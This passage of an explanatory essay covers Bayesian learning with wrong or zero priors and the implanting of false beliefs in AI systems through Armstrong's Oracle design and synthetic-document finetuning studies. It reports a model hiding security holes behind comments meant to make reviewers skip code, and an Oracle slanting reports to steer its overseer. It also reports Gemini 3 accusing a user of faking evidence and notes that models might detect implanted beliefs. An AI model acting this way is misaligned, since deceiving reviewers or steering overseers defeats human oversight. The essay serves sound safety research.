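| What the robot might believe about its gauge | Forecast of a "leak" reading | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.1 | 1.76 |
| It is stuck | 1 | infinite |
| It reads "leak" at random half the time | 0.5 | 0.37 |
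| It reads backwards | 0.9 | 0 |

The divergence for the stuck-gauge hypothesis is infinite because the hypothesis assigns zero probability to something that happens. If the support contains only the first two rows, the robot must settle on the hypothesis that the gauge works, however poor its forecasts are. If the builders add the hypothesis that the readings are random, the robot will settle on that one and forecast 0.5. It can forecast correctly only if the support includes a gauge that reads backwards, because a backwards gauge on a sound tank behaves exactly like a working gauge on a leaking tank.

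Suppose the robot assigns a probability of one in a million to the gauge being backwards and doesn't consider that its readings might be random. After five "leak" readings and one "no leak", the probability of a backwards gauge is still below 0.01. Each further "leak" reading multiplies the odds of a backwards gauge over a working one by 9, so four more raise the probability to 0.98. The robot then predicts another "leak" reading with probability 0.88, close to the correct 0.9, so the backwards gauge plays the same role for this robot as the miracle did for Armstrong's agent.

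Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle on a single hypothesis when several are equally close to the truth. For example, an agent watching a fair coin might allow only two possibilities, a 0.4 or a 0.6 probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds swing without limit in both directions, so the agent never stops switching between near certainty of 0.6 and near certainty of 0.4.

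In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that gives a condition for full recovery. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it using two agents who start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. If the second agent gives a positive probability to every event that the first does, the first agent is certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in reverse, both agents are certain of this. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible.

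In the tank example, the first agent is an observer who knows that the tank leaks and the gauge works, and the second is the robot. The condition concerns only patterns of readings, so the robot can meet it while giving a leak zero probability. If the robot allows for a backwards gauge, it gives every pattern at least a millionth of the probability that the observer does, and the theorem applies. If it allows only for working and stuck gauges, the condition fails, because the robot gives no probability to a long-run share of 90% "leak" readings, which the observer considers certain. This failure is easy to miss because the robot still gives some probability to every finite run of readings.

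The one-in-a-million prior also limits how much worse the robot's forecasts can be than the observer's while it recovers. Each forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the reading that came up. The robot always gives a run of readings at least a millionth of the probability the observer gives it, so its total score can never fall behind the observer's by more than log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If the robot's model left out the backwards gauge, it would fall behind by an average of 1.76 per reading after ruling out a stuck gauge, and the total would have no limit.

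Blackwell and Dubins's condition is stricter than an agent needs if it cares only about the near future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that two agents' forecasts of near-future events can become close at almost all times even when the condition fails, for instance when one agent's prior is spread around the other's. If the robot drops its ideas about gauges and spreads its prior evenly over every possible long-run rate of "leak" readings from 0 to 1, it gives zero probability to any exact rate, including 90%. Yet after 90 "leak" readings in 100, it gives a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, that the next reading will be "leak".

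Armstrong's agent therefore recovers only if it initially gives some probability to a world in which Kennedy survived but all later evidence suggests that he died. An agent that was also certain that miracles never happen might have to keep believing in the conspiracy, or in whichever other possibility best fit the evidence among those it had not ruled out.

Even a complete recovery would extend only to predictions of what both agents observe. The robot that believes the gauge is backwards forecasts the readings well, but it has no reason to shut the valve, because it is certain that nothing is escaping. If it finds a puddle, it will need another explanation. The theorem also assumes that both agents observe the same data. If a false belief changes what an agent does, and its actions change what it sees, more evidence can make its other beliefs worse.

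### Certain of an inflated ability

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, analyse an agent of this kind. In each period the agent chooses an action and sees the output, which depends on the action, the agent's ability, random noise and an outside condition it does not know, such as how good its teammate is. The agent starts with a correct prior over the outside condition and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its only mistake is to be certain that its ability is higher than it really is.

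Here is a simple version, leaving out the noise:

output = ability + θ − (effort − θ)²

The outside condition is θ. A higher θ raises output directly, and the best effort equals θ. Suppose the agent's true ability is 1 but it is certain that its ability is 1.2, and θ is 5. The agent begins with the correct estimate of θ, so it chooses an effort of 5.

It expects an output of 6.2 and gets 6 on average. Since it cannot doubt its ability, it concludes that θ is lower than it thought. To explain an output of 6 it needs

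1.2 + θ − (5 − θ)² = 6

which gives θ = 4.83, an estimate 0.17 too low. (A value of 6.17 also fits, but suppose the agent takes the one nearer its starting belief.) If the agent could not change its effort, the matter would end there. Its estimate of θ would be wrong, but it would predict its output correctly and lose nothing.

But the agent can change its effort, which it lowers to 4.83 to match its new estimate. That is below the best effort, so output falls to 5.97. The agent thinks its effort is now ideal, so it expects 1.2 + 4.83 = 6.03, and it again attributes the shortfall to θ. If it keeps each level of effort long enough to learn the average output, its next estimates are 4.77 and 4.75, and later estimates keep falling by smaller amounts.

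To find where they stop, let d be how far the estimate is below 5. The agent expects an output of 6.2 − d, and the output it gets is 6 − d². These are equal when

d² − d + 0.2 = 0

The relevant solution is d = 0.28, where the agent expects an average output of 5.92 and gets it. Heidhues and colleagues call this a *stable belief* because the agent has no reason to change it. They prove that under fairly general conditions the agent's beliefs converge to the stable belief with probability 1.

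In the simple version there may be no stable belief. If the agent overrates its ability by Δ, the equation becomes d² − d + Δ = 0, which has no real solution when Δ is greater than 0.25. With Δ = 0.3, the estimate of θ is 0.24 too low after the first round, 0.86 too low after the tenth and 2.5 too low after the fourteenth, and it keeps falling. When the estimate is d too low, the agent expects an output of 6.3 − d and gets 6 − d², which is always less. The shortfall is smallest, at 0.05, when the estimate is 0.5 too low. Beyond that point, each cut to the estimate lowers the agent's output by more than it lowers its expectations. Heidhues and colleagues use an example of the same form but limit how steeply the loss from a wrong effort can rise, so their agent always has a stable belief. Even then, the agent's loss can be an arbitrarily large multiple of its overconfidence.

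They also find that the agent does worse when getting the action right matters more. In the simple version, the estimate settles 0.23 too low when the squared term has a coefficient of 0.5, and 0.33 too low when the coefficient is 1.2. The larger coefficient makes each mistaken adjustment more harmful, so the agent needs a more pessimistic view of θ to explain the results.

Underrating one's ability is less dangerous than overrating it. An agent that is certain its ability is 0.8 gets more output than it expects and raises its estimate of θ, at first by 0.28. It then raises its effort too far and output drops, so it lowers its estimate, which settles 0.17 too high. Its adjustments tend to correct the error in its estimate, whereas an overconfident agent's adjustments add to the error.

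The overconfident agent could look back over unlimited data and still find nothing wrong. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the noise it infers from the data, given its stable belief, has the same distribution as the noise it expected. The two distributions would differ if the agent had to keep trying other actions. In the simple version, an agent with a stable belief expects an output of 5.85 from an effort of 5 but would get 6. No value of θ explains both that output and the output from its usual effort. The agent doesn't discover this because it sees no reason to choose an effort of 5.

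The false certainty does no lasting harm when ability and θ affect output only through a single combined quantity, such as their sum. Someone who overrates himself and underrates his teammates by the same amount still gets the team's total ability right, so he chooses the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only case in which the agent is sure to end up with the best action whatever its true ability, its believed ability and θ. With the backwards gauge, too, one error cancelled the effect of another on the forecast.

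They offer some informal evidence that people behave like this. Research on management describes a manager who responds to a subordinate's disappointing work with closer control and duller tasks. The subordinate loses motivation, the work gets worse, and the manager tightens control again. But other causes could produce the same pattern. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tests this more directly. In this laboratory study, letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information did not correct their beliefs and in some cases made those beliefs less accurate.

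### When such errors last

An agent that only conditionalizes will keep any error of this kind forever, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, point out. They study populations instead. Each generation fits its model to the data that the previous generation's actions produced, and then does whatever looks best. Models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Now and then, a few members adopt a wider model that allows for more possibilities. (*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) considers an agent that can itself switch to a rival model.)

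A wider model may not displace a narrow one, even if it fits the data better. In one of their examples, people choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and pay a tax that rises sharply above a certain income. The best choice is 4. People who think that everyone pays the same share of income mistake their average tax rate for the rate on their next bit of income, so they choose 5. A few people then consider that the rate might rise with income. But all their data come from incomes near the point where the higher rate begins, so they infer that the rate rises that steeply everywhere. They cut their effort to 3 and end up worse off than the people with the cruder model, which therefore survives.

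Correcting one assumption at a time may also fail. Fudenberg and Lanzani mention Tycho Brahe's version of the Ptolemaic system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth and the planets and stars go round both. They argue that dropping either assumption alone did not improve the model's performance, and suggest this may help explain why the Ptolemaic system lasted more than a thousand years.

Variety in what people do makes errors easier to find, and the overconfident agent had no such variety. In another of their examples, buyers do not realise that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices. If every buyer bids the same middling price, none buys the best goods, so a buyer who starts to allow for a link between price and quality learns nothing that would justify a higher bid. If the buyers' tastes differ enough for some to bid more, the data include the best goods, and a buyer who allows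 for the link discovers that higher bids pay.

People who try something new may not benefit from it, even when others do. Doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, with terrible effects on the fetus. The disaster also showed that the drug stops blood vessels from growing, and doctors later used it successfully against myeloma, a cancer. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's terms, a change of model can fail for those who adopt it and still produce data that help others act better without changing their own models.

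A single agent could also limit the damage by allowing for the possibility that all its hypotheses are wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, starts with an agent that does not do this. It can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4 possible, and at first thinks them equally likely. The divergence from the truth is 0.31 for 0.9 and 0.08 for 0.4, so by Berk's theorem the agent settles on 0.4, the closer hypothesis. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about ten billion to one in favour of 0.4. The agent then bets on tails every time, expecting to win 0.2 per toss, but loses 0.2 on average because heads is more likely.

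Lanzani's alternative agent updates the weights of its models in the usual way but evaluates actions more cautiously. For each model q, it values an action at

the minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + D(p, q) / λ]

and averages these values using its posterior weights. It imagines that the true probabilities p might differ from its model in whatever way would hurt it most, but it discounts a possibility more heavily the further it is from the model. The number λ measures how worried it is about its models. It is the average amount per observation by which the agent's best model fits worse than the best unrestricted alternative, divided by a constant c.

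In the coin example, this shortfall approaches 0.08, so λ approaches 0.08 / c. With c = 0.16, λ is about 0.5, and the agent values a bet on tails at −0.05, whereas the ordinary Bayesian expected a gain of 0.2. The agent no longer relies on its model enough to bet, so it stops losing money. It is no closer to the truth, because 0.6 is still outside its support and 0.4 remains its best model.

How long the error affects the agent's behaviour depends on how strictly the agent judges its models. If it is so lenient that it attributes most of their failures to chance, and its behaviour settles, it ends up acting like an ordinary Bayesian who trusts those models. If it is too demanding, it ends up choosing as though the worst outcome its models allow were the true one. Lanzani shows that an agent using the rule for λ above avoids both extremes, although its behaviour may never settle. The agent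 can regain confidence in its models when they explain the results of a cautious action well, then try a bolder action whose results they explain badly, and return to caution.

This caution could explain why fewer people act on a simplified view of taxes than hold one. Lanzani cites work by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held beliefs that fit a simplified, proportional tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on such beliefs. People who doubt their understanding of the tax system would be less inclined to base their work decisions on it.

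## False beliefs installed on purpose in AI systems

Builders may want an agent to hold a false belief, as long as it changes the agent's behaviour as they intend and affects little else. Stuart Armstrong had such a use in mind when he wrote about the agent that denies Kennedy's assassination. He wanted an *Oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, to act as though nobody would ever read its answers.

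An Oracle that expects people to read its answers can use those answers to influence them. Suppose the tank robot reports to an engineer and has a stake in what she does next, such as whether she replaces it. It could then word its reports to steer her toward the outcome it prefers. If it were certain that she would never see the reports, it would have no reason to slant them. It would still need a reason to be accurate, so its score would have to come from something other than her reaction, such as an automatic comparison with the true state of the tank.

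### Changing the future but not the past

Armstrong's condition is that the false belief should leave the Oracle's view of the past almost unchanged. Let X be the event that someone reads the message, B any event before that moment, and A any event after it. He wants

P(B | X) ≈ P(B)

while P(A | X) may differ from P(A), because the future really does depend on whether anyone reads the message.

The Oracle is certain that X will not happen, so the condition also has to hold for an unread message. Suppose the robot writes its report after one "leak" reading, when its probability of a leak is 0.077. The engineer normally misses one report in a thousand. But if the tank is leaking, there is a 0.05 probability that fumes have emptied the building and nobody is there to read anything. Learning that she had read the report would barely change the probability of a leak, which would fall to 0.074.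 Being certain that she will not read it changes the probability a great deal:

P(leak | unread) = (0.077 × 0.05) / (0.077 × 0.05 + 0.923 × 0.001) ≈ 0.81

The builders only wanted to stop the robot from influencing the engineer, but they have also convinced it that the tank is probably leaking.

Armstrong therefore sends the message through a random process that might erase it, such as a noisy wire or a quantum event. The robot is then certain that this process will erase the message, not just that the message will go unread for some reason. Since the wire's noise is unrelated to the tank, the probability of a leak stays at 0.077. The process doesn't have to be truly random, as long as the Oracle can't work out what causes an erasure.

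The design fails if the Oracle discovers that the wire erases messages only when the building is hot. It is certain of the erasure, so it becomes equally certain that the building is hot. It will then look for a cause of the heat, and its beliefs about the past will start to change.

Armstrong can get the same behaviour without giving the Oracle a false belief, by making it care only about worlds in which the erasure happens. The value it expects from an answer is then

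P(erasure) × (expected value if the erasure happens) + P(no erasure) × 0

The Oracle's answer does not affect the probability of an erasure, so the Oracle ranks its possible answers exactly as it would if it were certain that an erasure would happen. It does this even if it correctly believes that someone will almost certainly read the message.

The belief causes trouble when the engineer reads the message and replies, because the Oracle then has to act as though she were replying to a message that no longer exists. Like the agent that denied Kennedy's assassination, it might start looking for a forger. Armstrong proposes resetting the Oracle, so that the belief has to last only while it writes one message.

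He warns against using a false fact to control an agent permanently. If the agent's expectations eventually become ordinary, as the Kennedy agent's did, the belief will stop affecting its behaviour as the builders intended.

### Training language models on false documents

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It has no entry for "leak" that a builder could set to zero, so researchers who want to install a false belief can instead train the model further on documents that take the false claim for granted. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers could use this method to overwrite a model's dangerous knowledge with falsehoods, mislead a badly behaved model about how closely they monitor it, or set a trap that makes such a model reveal its bad behavior.

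The method starts with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then plans and writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that might exist in that world, and revises them to remove inconsistencies. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 such documents for each claim. They also tested other models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

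Several of the false claims were about news events. One was that Elon Musk's Tesla pay deal had survived a court challenge, when the court had actually struck it down. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The models came to accept a wide range of these claims, but not the most blatantly false ones.

The result also depended on how the researchers tested the model. After training on the gravity documents, Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was true, it chose the inverse square law. Models favored the implanted claims least often on this second kind of test, and less often as the claims became less plausible.

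Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with two alternatives, testing 24 false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. One alternative put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The other, AlphaEdit, directly altered the parts of the model associated with a particular fact. For the document method, they mixed 40,000 false documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because the model otherwise brought up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

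The researchers tested whether a model would use a false claim as well as repeat it. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models generally used the claim in such tasks if they had learned it from documents or had it in their instructions, but direct editing mostly failed to produce this behavior.

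### When someone argues back

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling each one that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models that had the claim only in their instructions often abandoned it. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and often argued back with details from the invented world. Beliefs in the most blatantly false claims were again the least robust.

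Longer reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and prompted it to check its knowledge for contradictions. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) had almost no effect on how often it asserted the claims. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. When it reached an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer.

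When Wang and colleagues put a full account of the facts in the model's instructions, the model switched to the true answers on multiple-choice questions, but its answers to open questions changed much less.

A model might defend a claim without representing it as true, so Slocum and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it represents a statement as true or false. Standard probes classified most implanted claims as true, including those that came only from instructions. Models readily dropped the claims that came only from instructions when pressured, which makes the probes less convincing as a test of belief.

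A stricter test used probes to look for any consistent internal difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The model was smaller, Llama 3.1 8B, and each probe was trained on topics other than the one it was tested on. The probes still picked out most of the false claims, but they failed on all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five sets of claims about events shortly before that. Such a difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the claims, because a probe may detect something about the style of the documents. But a capable model might use the same difference to work out which of its beliefs were implanted.

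A model can also act on a claim that it recognises as false. In one test, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security holes in the code it wrote, and trained it to believe that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, which would have shown reviewers where to look. Yet when asked to consider the claim directly, it recognised it as false. The training was unnecessary here, because stating the claim in the instructions had the same effect. Armstrong's Oracle would also act on something it did not believe if it cared only about worlds with an erasure.

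### One model for thousands of false claims

Training a new model for every claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its instructions. They put the matching claim in the tag before each training document, so the model learned to continue as though the tagged claim were true. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

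An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the same system generated the training and test claims. The rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets but followed the same trend.

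The beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single claim. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure of a claim, then told it that authoritative sources said the opposite. The new model stuck to the claim more often than a model that only had the claim in its instructions, but less often than one trained on that claim alone.

Invented recent events were among the hardest claims to implant with the new method, though they had been among the easiest with the older one. The model had no other information about these events, so it tended to attribute them to its instructions.

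Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised its scores on several tests, but they caution that the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the claim any more firmly. To check, they used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many more of these when it used a false claim than when it had no claim in its instructions. The new model produced about as few for false claims as for true ones, both before and after the extra training.

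They also tested for side effects by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, using 24 real things and 24 fictional ones in each comparison. Models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling the two apart, while the new model kept most of the original's ability. Armstrong's condition is meant to prevent this sort of problem, where a belief about one event changes what an agent thinks about everything else. Training a model on thousands of documents about a false world can apparently cause it.

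One purpose of the new model is to study how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested, but it has not yet proved useful for this. In early trials, putting a claim in the tag did not clearly work better than putting it in ordinary instructions.

### Gemini 3 and the wrong year

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release. According to Storyboard18, the model insisted that the year was still 2024. Nobody had set out to give it this false belief. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first.

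Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles and images from 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model called them fabricated and accused him of using synthetic content. He wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Once it had access to live information, it accepted that the year was 2025 and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as saying it was suffering from "temporal shock".

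All of the first evidence came through Karpathy, so a single trick could explain it, much as tampering could explain the readings from both of the tank robot's gauges. He would have been almost as likely to supply another article if he were playing a joke as if the year were 2025. The results of a live search were harder to explain as a trick because he did not control them.

This is one person's account of one conversation, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answers. But another user had a similar experience. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the text "as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then continued editing.

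### A stubborn belief is not a certainty

None of these models is known to hold anything like a stored probability of one. The tank robot has a single probability for a leak and uses it everywhere. A language model has billions of numbers that together determine its text, and none of them is its probability that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if its behavior is consistent with the claim in a wide range of contexts, though they acknowledge some uncertainty about whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. By this standard, a model can believe something to a degree, or in some contexts and not in others, as Haiku did with gravity.

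Training does not work like conditionalization either. The language models changed their answers after training on 40,000 documents that recommended baking cakes at 450°F. A Bayesian agent certain that the right temperature was 350°F would have concluded that all of the documents were mistaken. Gemini 3 also changed its answer about the date, which it could not have done by conditionalization if it had been certain that the year was 2024.

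A short test may not distinguish a stubborn belief from a certainty, even in a Bayesian agent. Suppose one tank robot gives a leak a prior probability of zero and another gives it one in a million. After five "leak" readings, both are 99.9% sure that the gauge is stuck, and the second puts the probability of a leak at only 0.00006. The gauge then correctly reads "no leak" on a tank that both robots know is sound, and reads "leak" twice more on the original tank. The second robot's probability of a leak rises to 0.83, while the first robot's stays at zero.

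In a four-turn debate, the model gets more arguments but has no independent way to check which side is right, so the debate is more like the first five readings than the check on another tank. Wang and colleagues point out that a model working as an agent would regularly encounter outside information and might gradually correct its implanted beliefs, but they have not thoroughly tested this.

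## Judging a prior by where it came from

Researchers who train a language model to recommend baking cakes at 450°F choose the temperature for reasons that have nothing to do with baking. If the model learned this, it would seem to have reason to doubt the temperature. The tank robot is in a similar position if it learns that its builders copied its leak prior of 0.01 from the manual for a sturdier make. But the robot can treat the number as a mistake only if another part of its model covers where the number came from.

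### Entries that other entries can correct

Suppose the builders aren't sure which make of tank they have bought. They give the robot a probability of 0.9 that it is the sturdy make, in which one tank in a hundred leaks, and 0.1 that it is a weaker make, in which one in five does. Before any reading, the robot's probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

The robot then reads the service records of twenty other tanks of the same make, four of which leaked. Such records are about 5,300 times more probable if the make is the weaker one. The probability of the weaker make rises to 0.998, and the probability that this tank leaks rises to just under 0.2. The robot has in effect replaced 0.01 with 0.2 by ordinary conditionalization.

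This was possible because the model has levels. The leak rate governs the probability that this tank leaks, and a higher level contains the robot's beliefs about which leak rate applies. An agent can correct an entry in its model if a higher level contains beliefs about that entry. This robot's model has no level above the 0.9 and the 0.1, so they are its prior in the strict sense. The builders could add another level, perhaps about how often their supplier mislabels tanks. The robot could then correct the 0.9 as well, but it would have no higher level for correcting its beliefs about the supplier.

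Which level counts as the top depends partly on where one starts counting. In the comments on researcher Abram Demski's post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018), one participant called a 0.6 probability of winning the lottery a worthless prior. Another replied that it looks worthless only to someone who already knows how many tickets people buy and how many win.

On this account, calling a prior a mistake means that a higher level of the same model gives the agent grounds to revise it. The top level has no level above it, so it can't be a mistake in that sense, however strange its contents.

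### Hanson's pre-prior

The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, proposes a test that applies to the whole prior. He starts from cases where a belief's history seems to discredit it. In one, a person firmly convinced that fleas sing learns that the conviction came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief would seem irrational. In a later restatement, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he imagines learning that somebody put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random. You would probably want to reverse the change.

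In the usual Bayesian models, each agent's prior is the same in every possible state of the world, so nobody can be uncertain about who has which prior, or assign probabilities to how the priors arose. Hanson therefore places the usual model inside a larger one. Each state of the larger model pairs an ordinary state of the world with a list of which agent received which prior. A *pre-prior*, written q, assigns probabilities to these pairs. It represents what the agent could reasonably have believed before finding out which prior it would get.

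An agent is *pre-rational* if, for every ordinary event E and every prior p that it might have received,

q(E | the agent received prior p) = p(E)

In words, the agent's prior must be what it would get by starting from its pre-prior and conditioning on the fact that it received that prior. Where there are several agents, the pre-prior of agent i has to satisfy

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

Every agent's prior appears on the left of this equation, but only agent i's own prior appears on the right. So given its own prior, the other agents' priors give agent i no further information about any event. Agent i must believe that its own prior would have been different only in situations where the events had different probabilities, and that the others' priors track the truth only to the extent that they vary with its own. Hanson summarises this as the belief that "my prior had special origins".

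Suppose you had an equal chance of inheriting a gene for optimism from your mother or a gene for pessimism from your father, and your sister had the same chances in a separate draw. Under Mendel's rules of inheritance, you would not be more likely to get the optimism gene in a world where optimism was more appropriate. If you accept those rules, pre-rationality does not allow that draw to make you more hopeful than your sister. Hanson allows that a prior might depend on attitudes common to the whole species, since those would not make its members differ.

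His main example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their priors. Suppose Ann gives an open universe a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. Ann also thinks the two priors were just as likely to have been assigned the other way round. Pre-rationality requires her pre-prior to give an open universe 0.8 if the priors were assigned as they actually were and 0.3 if they were swapped, which averages to 0.55. By Bayes' rule, she must then believe that she had a 0.73 chance of getting the higher number if the universe is open (0.8 × 0.5 / 0.55), but only a 0.22 chance if it is closed (0.2 × 0.5 / 0.45). Bob must believe the same kind of thing about himself. No known process of inheritance links a person's genes to the size of the universe, and none favours both Ann and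 Bob at once.

If Ann and Bob agree enough about where their priors came from, they must therefore share a prior. Hanson wanted to defend this conclusion because Bayesians with a common prior can't knowingly persist in disagreeing, although people constantly do.

One difficulty is that Ann learned about genetics during her life, whereas the pre-prior describes beliefs from before she had any. Hanson deals with this by letting both sides of the condition take account of background information B:

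q(E | p, B) = p(E | B)

B can include whatever the agent has since learned about how priors arise.

### Two robots and a coin toss

In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai applied the condition to a simple robot. A programmer tosses one coin to decide what the robot will believe about another. If the first coin lands heads, the programmer builds the robot to assign a probability of 0.6 to the second landing heads. If the first coin lands tails, that probability is 0.4.

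Suppose that the robot has the 0.6 and learns how it got it. A natural pre-prior would give each of the two priors a probability of 0.5, give heads a probability of 0.6, and treat the two tosses as independent. Conditional on the robot's having received the 0.6, the probability of heads is 0.6, as the condition requires. Conditional on its having received the 0.4, it should be 0.4, but it is still 0.6, because the deciding toss carries no information about the other coin. Changing the numbers won't help. Independence makes the two conditional probabilities equal, and they cannot be equal if one is 0.6 and the other 0.4. The condition can hold only if the tosses are correlated, for example like this:

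| | Other coin lands heads | Other coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot received 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Robot received 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The programmer insists that there is no such correlation, and the robot has no reason to think otherwise.

Hanson replied that an agent with a consistent and reasonable pre-prior should keep it and change its prior to whatever the condition then requires. Dai pointed out that this doesn't change the robot's prior. The robot's pre-prior already gives heads 0.6, and conditioning on the prior it received still gives 0.6. The condition fails only for the robot that the programmer didn't build. If the robot's pre-prior treated the other coin as fair, Hanson's method would give 0.5 whichever prior the robot received. So the method works if the pre-prior doesn't share the fault that the agent wants to remove from its prior.

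Dai suggested another way to reach 0.5. The two possible robots are so alike that each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done the same. Suppose we measure error by the squared distance between the probability of heads and the outcome, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The robot with the 0.6 prior expects an error of 0.24 from its own prior and 0.28 from the other robot's, for a total of 0.52. If both moved to 0.5, it would expect 0.25 from each, for a total of 0.50. The robot with the 0.4 prior gets the same totals when it calculates using its own prior. Each robot therefore expects less total error if both move, but this gives them a reason to move only if each cares how accurate it would have been had the deciding coin landed the other way.

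Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, objected with a case in which the two possible priors are not equally good. The prize in a lottery with a thousand tickets is a kit for building an AI. Riana wins and builds an AI that gives any lottery ticket a 1/1000 probability of winning. If Sally had won, she would have built one that gave her next ticket a probability of 1/10, because she believes tickets in her hand are lucky. Riana's AI knows all this. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that if Sally had built it, her next ticket really would have had a 1/10 chance of winning. Surely it is right to believe instead that its estimate would have been mistaken.

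Hanson agreed that an agent which reasonably thinks this about itself is not pre-rational as he had defined the term. He said his main target was the claim that sensible people who all accept that the others are sensible can still have different priors. This weakens his position considerably if pre-rationality is meant to be a general test for faulty priors, because Riana's AI has a good prior and still fails the test. The argument is much stronger when the alternatives are symmetrical, as they are with the coin or the genes, and the agent has no reason to prefer the prior it happened to get, but Sally's AI would claim to have such a reason.

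Dai argued that if agents should treat their priors as something they happened to receive, they should treat their values the same way, and pre-rational agents would then have to want the same things. He took this as a reason to doubt the whole idea. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't vary when only the believer does, while values are about the person who has them.

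In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski shares Hanson's sense that something is wrong with the coin-toss robot, even though it breaks no law of probability, but he agrees with Dai that Hanson gives it no way to fix this. Hanson replied in the comments that a method for becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask, and that he had only meant to add one more constraint. Demski compared this to John Nash's work on equilibrium in game theory, which did not explain how players would reach an equilibrium. He thought nobody should have required that of Nash at the outset, but that if nobody ever finds a way to become pre-rational, that will count against Hanson's constraint.

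The discussion also considered what prior an agent should move to. A sceptic imagined that everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the number as their prior, so that the average prior is 0.35. The sceptic asked why anyone should exchange one meaningless number for another. Someone replied that the average has the same bias as a single roll but less variance. Moving to 0.35 reduces the expected squared error by 0.029, whether the proposition is true or false. But the new prior still has nothing to do with the proposition, and anyone who rolled a six for a true proposition ends up with a less accurate prior.

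Demski also worries that real agents don't have a pre-prior, so it is unclear why a condition on pre-priors should matter to them. He would prefer to state the idea within the agent's own prior, and he describes a robot for which this looks possible. Cosmic rays occasionally alter the beliefs in its memory, and each hit in effect gives the robot a new prior. Its designers could set up its probabilities so that it repairs itself when it finds evidence of a hit, if the damage is not too great. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a similar case, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's level of optimism by mashing the number pad. The AI's learning is otherwise excellent, so the setting distorts only its views on what it has yet to learn.

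### A zero in damaged memory

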